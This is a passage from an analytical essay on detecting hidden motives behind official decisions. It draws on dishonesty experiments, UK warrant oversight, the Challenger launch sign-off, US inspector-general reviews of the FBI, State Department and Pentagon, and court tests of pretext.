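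Half of the partners in the main version claimed a match in all twenty rounds. Five of the people who rolled first reported a six every time, and all five of their partners claimed a match every time. Among the other fifteen pairs, only five partners claimed a match every time. A blatant lie by the first person seems to have encouraged the second to lie too, when someone signing off is supposed to catch the lie.

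Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined 123 experimental treatments from 34 papers, covering 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. People lied more when their partners did, and lying grew as the rounds went on. The correlation in the formula above may therefore not be a fixed property of two signers. Colleagues who approve each other's work for years could drift towards a common standard, which is a reason to rotate them. Leib and colleagues also found less lying outside the laboratory and in tasks where it hurt a third party, so the rates from die-rolling games probably overstate what would happen with a contract or a war. On the other hand, larger payments increased lying. (Retractions over alleged data fraud have since damaged confidence in research on dishonesty, but ten of the combined papers used Weisel and Shalvi's task, and other teams wrote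 some of them.)

### When the second person gains nothing

Weisel and Shalvi also tried removing one partner's stake. When the second person earned a fixed €1 per round, matches fell from 81.5% to about 42%. That was still more than twice the honest rate, so some people lied purely to benefit a partner they would never meet. Fixing the first person's pay instead had almost the same effect, even though only the second person could produce a match. An organisation that removes the reviewer's bonus but keeps the proposer's may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

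*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, by Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence in favour of a disinterested second person. It reports an online experiment with 2,506 participants in nine countries, in which an investor could offer a public servant a bribe. A deal took 15 of a bystander's 25 points. Some investors also faced a separate monitor, who could give up 5 points to report the attempt. A reported investor had a 50% chance of losing 20 points. Investors were about 10 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe when a monitor was present.

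This happened even though a purely selfish monitor would never have paid to report anyone. Investors who expected a report were about 20 points less likely to offer a bribe, and once Alysandratos and colleagues accounted for that expectation, the monitor's presence made almost no further difference. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so honest investors may have expected monitors to be honest too. The beliefs were also partly wrong, since investors feared German monitors most but American monitors reported more often.

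The monitor could report but not veto, so this was not strictly a second sign-off. But it suggests that much of a reviewer's effect comes before any review, through what people expect the reviewer to do. If everyone expects a signer to approve, that signer will deter nobody, even with full power to refuse.

### What a low refusal rate means

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is meant to provide an independent second signer for surveillance warrants. A minister (or a senior police officer, for some police warrants) decides whether to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, then reviews the decision. People usually call this the double lock. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner reviews it within three working days.

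The latest figures are in the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, the commissioners' own office. In 2024 the commissioners considered 3,059 warrants to intercept particular people's communications and refused one. They considered 3,036 warrants for targeted equipment interference, which mostly means hacking into devices, and refused eight. About 14% of the approved warrants in these two categories were urgent. Across all powers, the commissioners refused 13 applications.

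Nine refusals in 6,095 warrants is about 0.15%, which looks like a rubber stamp to a critic. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* interprets a similarly low number as a sign that public authorities prepare applications carefully and commissioners examine them rigorously. An authority that knows a judge will read its applications has good reason to drop the weak ones.

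The refusal rate alone cannot show how well the commissioners catch bad warrant applications, because it also depends on how many applications deserve refusal. Suppose the commissioners never refuse a good application. If 0.2% of applications are bad and they catch 75% of those, they refuse 0.15% of all applications. They also refuse 0.15% if 3% are bad and they catch 5% of those. Out of 6,000 applications, they would approve three bad ones in the first case and about 170 in the second.

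Some evidence suggests that the commissioners do more than sign applications. In 93 cases in 2024 they asked for clarification before deciding, and in most of those the applicant then supplied enough information or revised the application. A count of refusals misses these corrections. But 93 is small compared with the more than 6,000 warrants in the two largest categories, and a request for more information does not show that the original application was improper. A better test would be to give a random sample of approved applications to another commissioner who did not know the first result, or to add deliberately flawed applications without telling the commissioners.

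The arrangement is weaker on information, because the commissioners depend heavily on what the applicant tells them. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, on MI5's handling of an informant, says that MI5 officers failed in their duty of candour, the duty to disclose the whole relevant truth, and that on one occasion MI5 should have checked further before informing IPCO. In 2023 the then foreign secretary refused to give the Commissioner documents, which no public authority had done before, and the Commissioner got them only in September 2024, after challenging the refusal. A judge who has only a warrant application depends on the applicant in the same way, although neither of these cases was about approving a warrant. Errors in the FBI's applications to watch Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, showed this problem in the United States.

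The rules for intercepting MPs' communications also show why it matters who the extra signer is. A minister normally needs approval from both the prime minister and a commissioner, who is a judge. The judge is the better protection against a minister who wants to damage the opposition, because the prime minister leads the party that would benefit. However, such a minister would still hide that motive by giving the judge an operational reason.

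### The signature before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters had let hot gas escape. Before the launch, contractors had certified in writing that their parts were ready, and NASA managers at successive levels had then endorsed or reviewed the certificates.

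The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, found no mention of the O-ring problems in the flight's readiness papers. Yet since 1982 NASA had classed the seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. A NASA project manager had waived a formal launch restriction six times in a row, and the senior officials responsible for the launch didn't know the restriction existed. Officials at each level relied on what those below them chose to report, so the extra signatures added almost no separate information.

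The forecast for the morning of the Challenger launch was about 26°F. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. They came back recommending a launch, although their engineers still objected. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would not sign, so Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed and faxed it instead. McDonald could refuse, but he could not block the launch, because NASA would accept a signature from someone else at the company.

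Kilminster's fax gave technical reasons for launching and did not mention the engineers' objections. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, at NASA's urging and against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center says the managers feared that NASA would stop using Thiokol as its only booster supplier. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a consultancy's account, reports a similar claim about a bid for a new contract. It also mentions a suspicion that the launch had to precede President Reagan's State of the Union address that evening, but adds that nobody ever proved such political pressure.

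In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the idea that the decision to launch was a self-interested calculation. She argued that engineers and managers gradually came to accept damage to the O-rings as normal. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, they openly revised how much damage they would tolerate, using the official procedures. On the evening before the launch, in her account, the managers were following the rules of a culture that expected solid numbers to support objections. The engineers' numbers were inconsistent, since gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F.

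The Commission's own evidence supports much of this. In its history of the joint, the Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Even Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued hardest against the launch, testified that he had been comfortable flying with the joint in normal conditions. Vaughan's explanation therefore accounts well for the years of waivers, unlike a theory about commercial pressure on one evening.

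It is less convincing about the reversal itself. The engineers had worked in the same culture, with the same damaged seals, and they still opposed the launch. Thiokol's managers changed the recommendation without new test results, after an important customer had reacted badly to it. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blamed that private discussion for the launch and called it unethical. But the timing fits both explanations, because managers who sincerely thought the engineers' case was weak would also have changed their minds after hearing it criticised. To show that the commercial motive was decisive, we would need to know whether Thiokol would have given way to a customer whose business it did not need. Both explanations could also be true, since years of accepting the damage could have given the managers a respectable technical argument for doing what their customer wanted.

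The signed papers could not have settled the question. The Commission learned of the teleconference from McDonald, and without testimony it might not have known to ask. A rule requiring Thiokol's managers to record why they had changed their minds would have helped in one respect, by making them explain why they had overruled their engineers. But they would probably have given much the same reason as Kilminster did.

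## What inspector-general reviews can and cannot establish

Within the US government, finding witnesses like Allan McDonald is often the job of an inspector general, an official who investigates a government body from inside it, with legal powers and some independence. Most federal inspectors general work under the Inspector General Act of 1978. They can read files that journalists never see, and in several prominent reviews they have asked directly whether officials acted from improper motives, which include political loyalty and prejudice as well as self-interest.

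### From complaint to published report

A review usually begins with a complaint, a press story or a request from Congress. Inspectors general therefore mostly examine decisions that someone already suspects, and a well-hidden motive may never prompt a review.

The investigators then collect documents. The Act entitles them to their own agency's records, and Congress strengthened that right in 2016 after several agencies resisted it. They can also subpoena documents from companies and other outsiders. Messages on an official's private phone or email account are harder to get, because the agency does not hold them.

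Access to witnesses varies more. Current employees generally have to cooperate or risk discipline. Most inspectors general cannot force a former employee to talk, although the Pentagon's has some power to do so. None has authority over the White House, which has no inspector general of its own. Some departments have further limits. The attorney general and the defense secretary can stop certain reviews for reasons such as national security, though Congress must then receive an explanation. Complaints about the professional conduct of Justice Department lawyers go to a separate office that answers to the attorney general. (An outside auditor of an AI company usually has only the access that its contract provides.)

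Inspectors general normally need a preponderance of the evidence to find misconduct, meaning it more likely than not occurred. On motive, they often report only whether they found evidence. An investigator who thinks there is a 40% chance that a political reason was decisive and one who thinks the chance is 2% could both report that they found no evidence of a political motive, because neither has a document or witness to cite.

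Before an inspector general publishes a report, the agency sees a draft and can reply. Steve Linick, then the State Department's inspector general, told a House committee in 2019 that the department would review and answer two of his reports before the public saw them, according to Government Executive's *Investigations Into Mistreatment of State Department Workforce are in 'Final Stages'* (2019). A reply can correct mistakes, but the draft also shows the people under investigation which parts of their account the evidence contradicts. The published report sometimes has secret appendices. An inspector general can recommend discipline or refer a case to prosecutors, but cannot punish anyone.

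### Hostile messages and clean findings

The most thorough public example concerns the FBI's investigation of Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server while she was secretary of state. In July 2016, FBI director James Comey publicly recommended no charges. On 28 October, 11 days before the presidential election in which Clinton was the Democratic candidate, he told Congress that the FBI had found more emails. Critics in both parties suspected political motives.

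Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, published his review in June 2018 after 17 months of work. His team read well over 1.2 million documents, including more than 100,000 text and instant messages, and interviewed more than 100 witnesses, an amount of material that few inquiries into motive have had.

According to the executive summary from Horowitz's office, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the team asked whether each decision rested on something other than the merits of the investigation and whether the stated reasons were a pretext. The team did not ask whether each decision was the best one, so Horowitz did not call a reasonable FBI choice improper even when he thought another option would have worked better.

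This rule keeps reviewers from treating every disagreement as a sign of bias, but it can also lead them to miss bias. The hiring experiments described earlier suggest that biased people often choose among respectable options and then give a respectable reason. Suppose an agent wants to protect a candidate and can reasonably obtain a laptop either by agreement or by subpoena. If the agent chooses agreement for political reasons, the choice passes Horowitz's test unless the agent told someone about that motive or wrote it down.

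Horowitz's team found that five FBI employees on the Clinton investigation had sent messages hostile to her opponent, Donald Trump, or supportive of her. The most damaging were between Peter Strzok, a senior agent, and Lisa Page, a lawyer who worked for the deputy director. In August 2016 Page asked for reassurance that Trump would never become president. Strzok replied, "No he won't. We'll stop it."

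Horowitz still found no documentary or testimonial evidence that bias had directly affected the specific investigative decisions he examined, such as relying on voluntary interviews and giving some witnesses limited immunity. No message connected the employees' opinions to those decisions, and most of the worrying messages concerned a different investigation, into Russian interference in the election. Strzok made none of the Clinton decisions alone. He and Page had also sometimes argued for tougher steps against Clinton, including search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. This point is the most persuasive, because people trying to protect her would be unlikely to do that.

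The clean findings applied only to the decisions the review examined. In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, Horowitz told Congress that his team had selected certain controversial decisions because it could not reconstruct everything in a year-long investigation. He warned against extending the findings to other decisions by the employees who had sent the messages. His team had also recovered some significant texts only the month before he testified, through forensic work on messages that would otherwise have been lost. Strzok, Page and Comey had all used personal email for some FBI business, so the official accounts were not a complete record.

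### The month when nothing happened

Horowitz reached a different conclusion about the FBI's delay in seeking a warrant to search a laptop. On 26 September 2016, FBI agents in New York obtained the laptop, which belonged to Anthony Weiner, a former congressman whose wife was a close aide to Clinton. Within days they told headquarters that it held about 347,000 emails, including some between the aide and Clinton. By 29 September, headquarters knew nearly every fact it later used to justify the warrant. Yet Horowitz found no sign that anyone there acted on the laptop from 4 October until the week of 24 October, by which time a worried agent had taken the matter to prosecutors.

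FBI officials said that they had been waiting for more information from New York, that they needed new legal authority to read the emails, that they did not expect the emails to matter, and that key staff had moved to the Russia investigation. Horowitz found none of these explanations persuasive. The FBI had known in early October that it needed a warrant, and during the same weeks it had found time to prepare talking points defending its earlier decision not to recommend charges.

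Horowitz wrote that, because of Strzok's messages, he did not have confidence that Strzok's decision to put the Russia investigation first was free from bias. But he did not find that bias had caused the delay. About 39 senior officials had probably heard about the laptop on 28 September, and Strzok's supervisor, about whom Horowitz found no evidence of bias, also knew of it. None of them corrected Strzok, though any of them could have if he was acting improperly, and they might have let the delay happen even if he had acted properly.

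This doubt required both a weak explanation and a known hostility. Horowitz also rejected Comey's reasons for announcing his July recommendation without the attorney general's approval, and called his concealment of the plan insubordinate. But Horowitz found no evidence that Comey was biased or trying to influence the election, and treated the announcement as a serious misjudgement.

Horowitz found no evidence that Comey's political preferences had influenced his October letter. He concluded instead that Comey expected Clinton to win, feared that the public would think her election illegitimate if the emails emerged afterwards, and worried that staying silent would damage the FBI and his own ability to lead it. Finding no political bias therefore did not rule out a personal motive, because a director's concern for his own ability to lead is at least partly self-interested, although it is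 hard to separate from concern for the institution.

### Seventeen errors and two views of the Russia investigation

Horowitz's next major review, published in December 2019, covered the Russia investigation, which most of the troubling messages had been about. He found that the FBI had enough reason to open it, and he found no "documentary or testimonial evidence" that political bias had influenced that decision. Strzok had taken part in the decision, but his supervisor made it. The FBI's rules also set a low threshold for opening an investigation, and a tip from a friendly government was enough to meet it.

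The phrase "documentary or testimonial evidence" limits the finding to what people wrote or said, and leaves out what a reader might infer from a pattern of conduct. The same report described such a pattern. Horowitz identified at least 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to a secret court for permission to monitor Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser. For example, the FBI had not told the court that another government agency had earlier approved Page as a contact. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for that agency.

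Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents responsible for the applications had intentionally misled the court, but he said he had received no satisfactory explanation. When a senator later asked whether he had concluded that bias played no part in any of the investigation, he said he had not.

A comparison with other cases helps show whether the errors came from bias or carelessness. In March 2020 Horowitz's office reported on a sample of 29 other FBI surveillance applications. The FBI could find no supporting file for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 each. Those cases had nothing to do with Trump, so sloppy work was clearly common. However, the Justice Department later judged only a handful of the errors in the sample to be material, whereas many of those in the Page applications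 concerned facts central to the case for monitoring him. Carelessness is therefore a much better explanation for why the Page applications contained errors than for why those errors were so serious.

Even in Clinesmith's case, where the same person had sent a hostile political message and falsified an email, the evidence did not prove that the hostility had caused the falsification. He was among the five employees whose political messages Horowitz had criticised in 2018, and he pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement. He maintained that he had believed the altered email was accurate. The judge thought he probably had, and sentenced him to probation.

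John Durham, a prosecutor whom Attorney General William Barr had asked to examine the origins of the Russia investigation, reached a different judgement in May 2023. He concluded that the FBI should not have opened a full investigation on raw, uncorroborated information, and that at least some of those involved had been predisposed to investigate Trump. He also described confirmation bias, with investigators giving too little weight to evidence against their theory.

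Durham had more coercive power than Horowitz, serving more than 190 grand jury subpoenas and conducting more than 480 interviews. But the two men disagreed mainly about which standard to apply. Horowitz asked whether the opening of the investigation met the FBI's low threshold and whether any document or witness showed an improper motive. Durham asked whether the FBI should have acted as it did, and compared this with its more cautious handling of matters involving Clinton. For example, the FBI had warned her representatives about suspected foreign attempts to gain influence with her, but gave Trump's campaign no equivalent warning.

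Comparing similar cases is a reasonable way to look for a motive that nobody wrote down. The comparison is weaker here because the cases differed in more than the candidate's party, including in who supplied the information and what it alleged. Durham's position also invited suspicion, since Barr had publicly criticised the Russia investigation before appointing him. Of the three people Durham's team prosecuted, only Clinesmith was convicted, and nobody faced charges over the decision to open the investigation. The two inquiries gave the public a detailed account of what the FBI did, but left two defensible opinions about why.

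### When the evidence was about the decision itself

Some reviewers have found improper motives. In 2006 the Bush administration removed nine US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts. A president may dismiss these officials, but removing one to influence a case for party advantage would be improper. The Justice Department told Congress that the removals were mainly for poor performance.

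In September 2008, a joint report by the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, and its professional-responsibility office concluded that David Iglesias, the US attorney in New Mexico, was removed because of complaints from Republican politicians and activists. The complainants thought he was doing too little about voter fraud and moving too slowly on a corruption case involving Democrats. The report rejected the explanation that he was removed for poor performance, so it identified both the pretext and the actual reason for his removal.

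The review could not establish the White House's full role. Karl Rove, the president's political adviser, and Harriet Miers, then the White House counsel, declined interviews, as did Senator Pete Domenici, who had complained about Iglesias. The White House also withheld internal documents. Fine recommended that a prosecutor continue the work. The attorney general appointed one, who decided in 2010 that the evidence did not support criminal charges. This did not contradict the earlier finding, because a dismissal can be politically motivated without being a provable crime.

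A smaller case shows more clearly what evidence can establish a motive. State Department OIG's *Review of Allegations of Politicized and Other Improper Personnel Practices* (2019) examined decisions affecting five career officials. The first was Sahar Nowrouzzadeh, an Iran specialist on temporary assignment to the department's policy planning office. On 14 March 2017, a conservative website called her a trusted Obama aide who had "burrowed" into the department. Political appointees circulated the article. One of them, Julia Haller, wrote that ending the assignment would be easy, that Nowrouzzadeh had been born in Iran (she was born in the United States), and that she had reportedly cried when Trump won. A few weeks later, Brian Hook, the head of policy planning, agreed to end her assignment about three months early.

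Hook told investigators that he had been about to bring in his own Iran specialist, Matthew McInnis, and that Nowrouzzadeh was not a "go-getter". The first explanation did not fit the dates. McInnis said that he first met Hook in late April, after Nowrouzzadeh's assignment had ended. In June, Hook asked a think-tank official to remind him of McInnis's name, and McInnis did not start until September. As for the second, Hook acknowledged that he barely knew Nowrouzzadeh, whose performance reviews were excellent.

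Linick concluded that Hook's account appeared to be a justification constructed afterwards. He also found that Hook would not have ended the employee's assignment early without prompting from others, who appeared to have acted on her perceived politics and birthplace. This comes unusually close to a finding of decisive influence. Linick found no message in which Hook himself gave an improper reason, but he could infer one because the surviving discussion concerned this particular decision and contained no proper reason, and because Hook's later explanations conflicted with the dates and with her record. Horowitz had far more messages in the Clinton case, but they contained no such discussion of the decisions.

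The department received the draft on 30 August 2019 and disputed the finding on 30 October, more than six weeks after the 16 September deadline. Hook now said that he had planned to hire someone else before McInnis. Linick's staff checked the documents, spoke to the newly named candidate and kept their conclusion. Good Morning America reported that the department told Linick it still rejected the finding and would not discipline Hook.

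A companion review of the department's international organisations bureau also found political pressure on career staff. According to Government Executive (2019), employees said that an appointee, Mari Stull, had called colleagues traitors and praised people who gave money to Republican candidates. These reviews suggest that inspectors general can find improper motives when officials discuss them openly. Officials may do so if they see loyalty to the president as a legitimate test.

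Linick's findings in the other four cases depended heavily on witnesses. In two of them, officials had moved career staff to work on a backlog of public-records requests, and he found no evidence of improper motives. In one of these two, other employees in similar positions had been treated the same way, which made a personal motive less likely.

The remaining two cases were inconclusive. In the first, Christine Ciccone, the deputy chief of staff, had directed the removal of a senior refugee official. She told his supervisor that she had "lost confidence" in him and mentioned that the White House suspected him of leaking to the media, but would not explain further. In her interview, she implied to Linick's staff that she had neither ordered nor recommended the removal. After seeing the draft report, she said the secretary of state had made the decision and told her to pass it on. Investigators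 found another possible innocent explanation, a dispute over new refugee checks, but Ciccone did not offer it. In the last case, a Middle East official lost a promotion and then his post. Hook said he had rejected the promotion because the White House wanted someone else for the job, and that some National Security Council staff thought the official was defeatist about Syria policy. But other witnesses said Ciccone and Margaret Peterlin, the chief of staff, had blocked the promotion and refused to say why. Peterlin declined an interview, and Ciccone told investigators she did not believe the proposal had ever been ready for a decision.

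An article in Just Security by a former colleague of Nowrouzzadeh criticised Linick for relying too heavily on emails. It noted that he appeared not to have interviewed Edward Lacey, a deputy who had called staff in Hook's office "Obama/Clinton loyalists", and that investigators had spent about six months trying to reach Ciccone. The criticism is fair, though interviewing someone determined to say little might not have added much. "Inconclusive" was at least more informative than "no evidence" would have been, because readers could see from it that important witnesses had not answered.

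### When the White House is on the other end of the conversation

The Pentagon inspector general's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) concerns a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, which the Pentagon awarded to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon, the losing bidder, alleged that President Trump had interfered because its founder, Jeff Bezos, owned *The Washington Post*. Guy Snodgrass, a former Pentagon speechwriter, wrote that in 2018 Trump had told Defense Secretary James Mattis to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid, and that Mattis had refused.

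The investigators had interviewed 18 of their 25 witnesses on this question before they approached Mark Esper, Mattis's successor, and his deputy, David Norquist. Pentagon lawyers told the investigators that neither man would discuss communications with the White House. The lawyers cited presidential communications privilege, which protects a president's confidential exchanges with close advisers. Unlike the deliberative-process privilege described earlier, this privilege can cover whole documents, including facts and material from after a decision, although courts can override it when the need is great enough.

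A Pentagon lawyer attended interviews with seven officials and claimed the privilege very broadly, applying it to conversations inside the Pentagon about anything the White House had said, and even to whether meetings about Amazon had taken place. On the lawyer's instructions, the officials did not answer when investigators asked whether anyone at the White House had suggested who should or should not win the contract.

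The inspector general's office argued that it was part of the executive branch, so answering its questions would not waive the privilege. It sent the White House a list of the unanswered questions. After repeated requests, the White House offered written answers, subject to its lawyers' review and with no promise about how many questions it would answer. The investigators declined because they could not have asked follow-up questions and did not expect full information. The dispute ended without a court deciding whether the privilege applied.

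The investigators believed that the staff who scored the bids and chose Microsoft had not been pressured by their superiors. All of the evaluators they interviewed denied feeling any pressure, but this is weak evidence because people are poor at recognising influences on themselves. It is more persuasive that White House staff and senior Pentagon officials did not know who most of the evaluators were, which would have made those evaluators difficult to pressure.

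That protection did not cover decisions higher up. Esper reviewed the whole programme, then withdrew from it because his son worked for IBM, an earlier bidder. Norquist then decided to go ahead with the award. The investigators asked him whether anyone at the White House had told him who should win, and the lawyer told him not to answer. Mattis said he did not recall the conversation Snodgrass described, and the investigators could neither confirm nor disprove it.

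The refusals alone should probably create little suspicion, because a White House that guards its confidentiality would object to such questions whether or not it had interfered. A failure to find interference at that level is also barely reassuring. In terms of the earlier likelihood-ratio example, reviewers who cannot ask the main question would catch very few of the real cases.

Some public accounts missed this distinction. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pentagon watchdog uncovers no Trump influence in $10B JEDI contract*, was literally correct but easy to misread. The Pentagon said the report should "close the door" on the controversy (Doubleday, 2020, *Pentagon claims new report should 'close the door' on cloud controversy*). Yet the investigators had not assessed whether Microsoft's bid was better, and a court had already found that Amazon was likely to prove an error in how the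 Pentagon evaluated part of that bid. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021.

Other competitors had also accused Pentagon officials of favouring Amazon. The inspector general confirmed ethics violations by two people, including Deap Ubhi, who had worked on the project and later joined Amazon, but judged that the procurement process had followed the rules. *New allegations regarding DoD OIG JEDI review* (2021), from Senator Charles Grassley's office, called that combination of findings odd. The findings are compatible, because an official's conflict of interest does not always change the result, but readers had to trust the investigators' judgement that this was such a case.

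Reviews of where to put the headquarters of US Space Command were inconclusive for more ordinary reasons. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the Air Force chose Huntsville, Alabama, over the existing site in Colorado. Trump later said he had made the choice single-handedly. In May 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found the selection process lawful and reasonable, but noted that officials had not kept all the records they should have. A month later, Congress's audit office found significant shortfalls in the process's transparency and credibility.

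President Biden decided in July 2023 to keep the headquarters in Colorado, and Alabama politicians suspected a political motive. In April 2025 the inspector general reported that investigators could not determine why the Air Force secretary had not announced a final decision to move to Alabama before Biden intervened. In September 2025 Trump ordered the move to Huntsville and said publicly that Colorado's use of postal voting had been a big factor. That reason came from his own statement rather than a review, and it does not prove what motivated him in 2021. Huntsville had also ranked first in the Air Force's own assessment, so Trump could easily have had mixed motives for the later decision.

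### Who can dismiss the reviewer

Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and the president can remove most of the important ones. In April 2020 Trump removed Fine, by then acting inspector general at the Pentagon, from that role. The Washington Examiner reported the change in its article on the JEDI review, which came out the same month. In May Trump dismissed Linick at the request of Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, whose conduct Linick was investigating. Neither removal shows what the president wanted from a particular review, but other inspectors general could see that they might be removed too.

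In 2022 Congress tightened the law, which now requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, with detailed reasons specific to the case. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without notice, in short emails that cited changing priorities. President Reagan had also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, and later reappointed some of them, but the notice requirement did not exist then.

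Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give the required notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later. Under this ruling, the notice rule delays a removal and requires the president to give reasons, but does little to keep an inspector general in office. Trump has meanwhile nominated replacements, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department, although the law says that presidents should select inspectors general without regard to party.

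Later reports can still have value despite these changes. The Pentagon's inspector general was among those dismissed, yet his former office still criticised the defense secretary in its December 2025 report on the Signal chat. Career investigators do most of the investigating, and they can still publish an unwelcome finding. The greater danger lies in choices that leave no visible trace, such as which complaints to pursue, how long to press a reluctant witness, and whether to write "inconclusive" or "no evidence". Since January 2025, readers have had more reason to ask who chose the reviewer and what would have happened to the reviewer after an adverse finding.

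The main reviews differed as follows:

| Case | Evidence available | Finding on motive | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton email investigation (2018) | Over 1.2 million documents, over 100,000 messages, over 100 witnesses | No evidence that bias directly affected the specific investigative decisions examined | Motives behind decisions outside the selection |
| Delay over the Weiner laptop (2018) | The same, with hostile messages and weak explanations | No confidence that Strzok's choice of priorities was free from bias | Whether bias caused the delay |
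| Russia investigation (2019) | Extensive FBI files and interviews | No documentary or testimonial evidence of bias in opening it | Why the FBI made 17 significant errors and omissions in the Page applications |
| Russia investigation, Durham (2023) | Over 480 interviews, grand jury subpoenas | Some officials predisposed to investigate Trump | Whether the FBI would have opened it without that predisposition |
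| Removal of US attorneys (2008) | Justice Department files and witnesses, but not key White House ones | Political complaints caused Iglesias's removal | The full role of the White House |
| Nowrouzzadeh's reassignment (2019) | Emails about the decision itself, dates that contradicted Hook | Improper considerations played a role | Hook's private reasons |
| Two other State Department officials (2019) | Emails, but evasive or absent decision-makers | Inconclusive | Why they lost their posts |
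| JEDI contract (2020) | Over 80 interviews, with seven witnesses barred from discussing the White House | Evaluators not under pressure from superiors | What the White House said to senior officials |
| Space Command headquarters (2022 and 2025) | Incomplete selection records, interviews | 2021 selection process reasonable; reason for the later delay undetermined | How much politics influenced either president |

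## How courts test whether the stated reason was the real one

The JEDI investigators could not make officials answer once a Pentagon lawyer told them not to. Judges have stronger powers. In the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and give sworn testimony, so a challenger can obtain emails that officials never expected to publish. A judge who finds the stated reason false can cancel the decision. Yet American judges rarely ask officials what they were thinking, and usually try to infer it from the circumstances.

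### Why judges rarely question officials

In United States v. Morgan (1941), the Supreme Court reviewed a cap that Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace had set on the fees charged by agents at the Kansas City stockyards. A lower court had let the agents question Wallace at length about how much of the evidence he had read and whom he had consulted. The Court said he should never have had to answer. Judges are not made to explain under oath how they reached a decision, and the justices thought officials deserved the same respect.

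Judges apply a "presumption of regularity", assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. They normally review only the administrative record, the file of documents that the agency says it considered. In a 1971 case about a highway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court said that when an agency has made formal findings, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith before questioning the people who made the decision.

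Courts have good reasons for this restraint. Answering every allegation of bad motive in person would leave a cabinet secretary little time for other work, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that many of the answers would be unreliable. But, as with deliberative-process privilege, a challenger often needs some evidence of bad faith before a court will let them look for more, and the agency decides what goes into the file.

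### The Arlington Heights list

In 1977 the Supreme Court set out the circumstantial evidence that judges can use instead. Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black, had refused to rezone land for 190 subsidised homes intended for tenants of all races. The developer alleged racial discrimination. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion told judges to consider:

- the pattern of effects, which occasionally settles the matter alone, as when Alabama redrew the boundary of Tuskegee in 1957 to exclude nearly all its Black voters and no white ones
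- the historical background, especially earlier decisions taken for improper reasons
- the sequence of events, such as a sudden rezoning just after officials learn who plans to build
- departures from normal procedure, or from the criteria that officials usually apply
- statements from the time, including minutes and reports.

The developer lost. The village had reserved the land for single-family homes since 1959 and had followed its usual procedure, and its officials had talked almost entirely about zoning. That evidence fits an honest decision, but prejudiced officials who followed the rules and chose their words carefully would have left much the same record.

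On the same day, the Court explained how to treat mixed motives in a case about Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher. Doyle had engaged in protected speech by telling a radio station about a staff dress code, and he had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board cited both when it declined to rehire him. The Court said that once Doyle showed that his speech was a motivating factor, the board had to prove it would have made the same decision without it. Powell adopted the same rule in Arlington Heights.

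Courts using this test decide whether a self-interested motive changed the outcome, but the decision-maker has to prove that it didn't. That is a serious disadvantage when the decision they would have made without the motive never took place.

### The census citizenship question

In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were US citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters, and told Congress that the department had initiated the request. The Census Bureau's experts had advised against the question because they expected it to discourage households with noncitizens from responding and thought existing government records would provide better data.

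The file the government first gave the court largely supported Ross's account. In June 2018, he added a memo acknowledging that he had been considering the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. Judge Jesse Furman, who was hearing the case in New York, ordered the government to complete the file and allowed further discovery.

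The emails contradicted Ross. In May 2017, seven months before the Justice Department's letter, he had complained that nobody had acted on his months-old request for a citizenship question. His aide Earl Comstock replied that they needed to get the Justice Department to ask for it. Comstock asked that department's immigration-court office and then the Department of Homeland Security, and both declined. The Justice Department's civil-rights division made the request only after Ross contacted the attorney general. It then refused to meet the Census Bureau to discuss better sources of data, which is hard to explain if it wanted the data.

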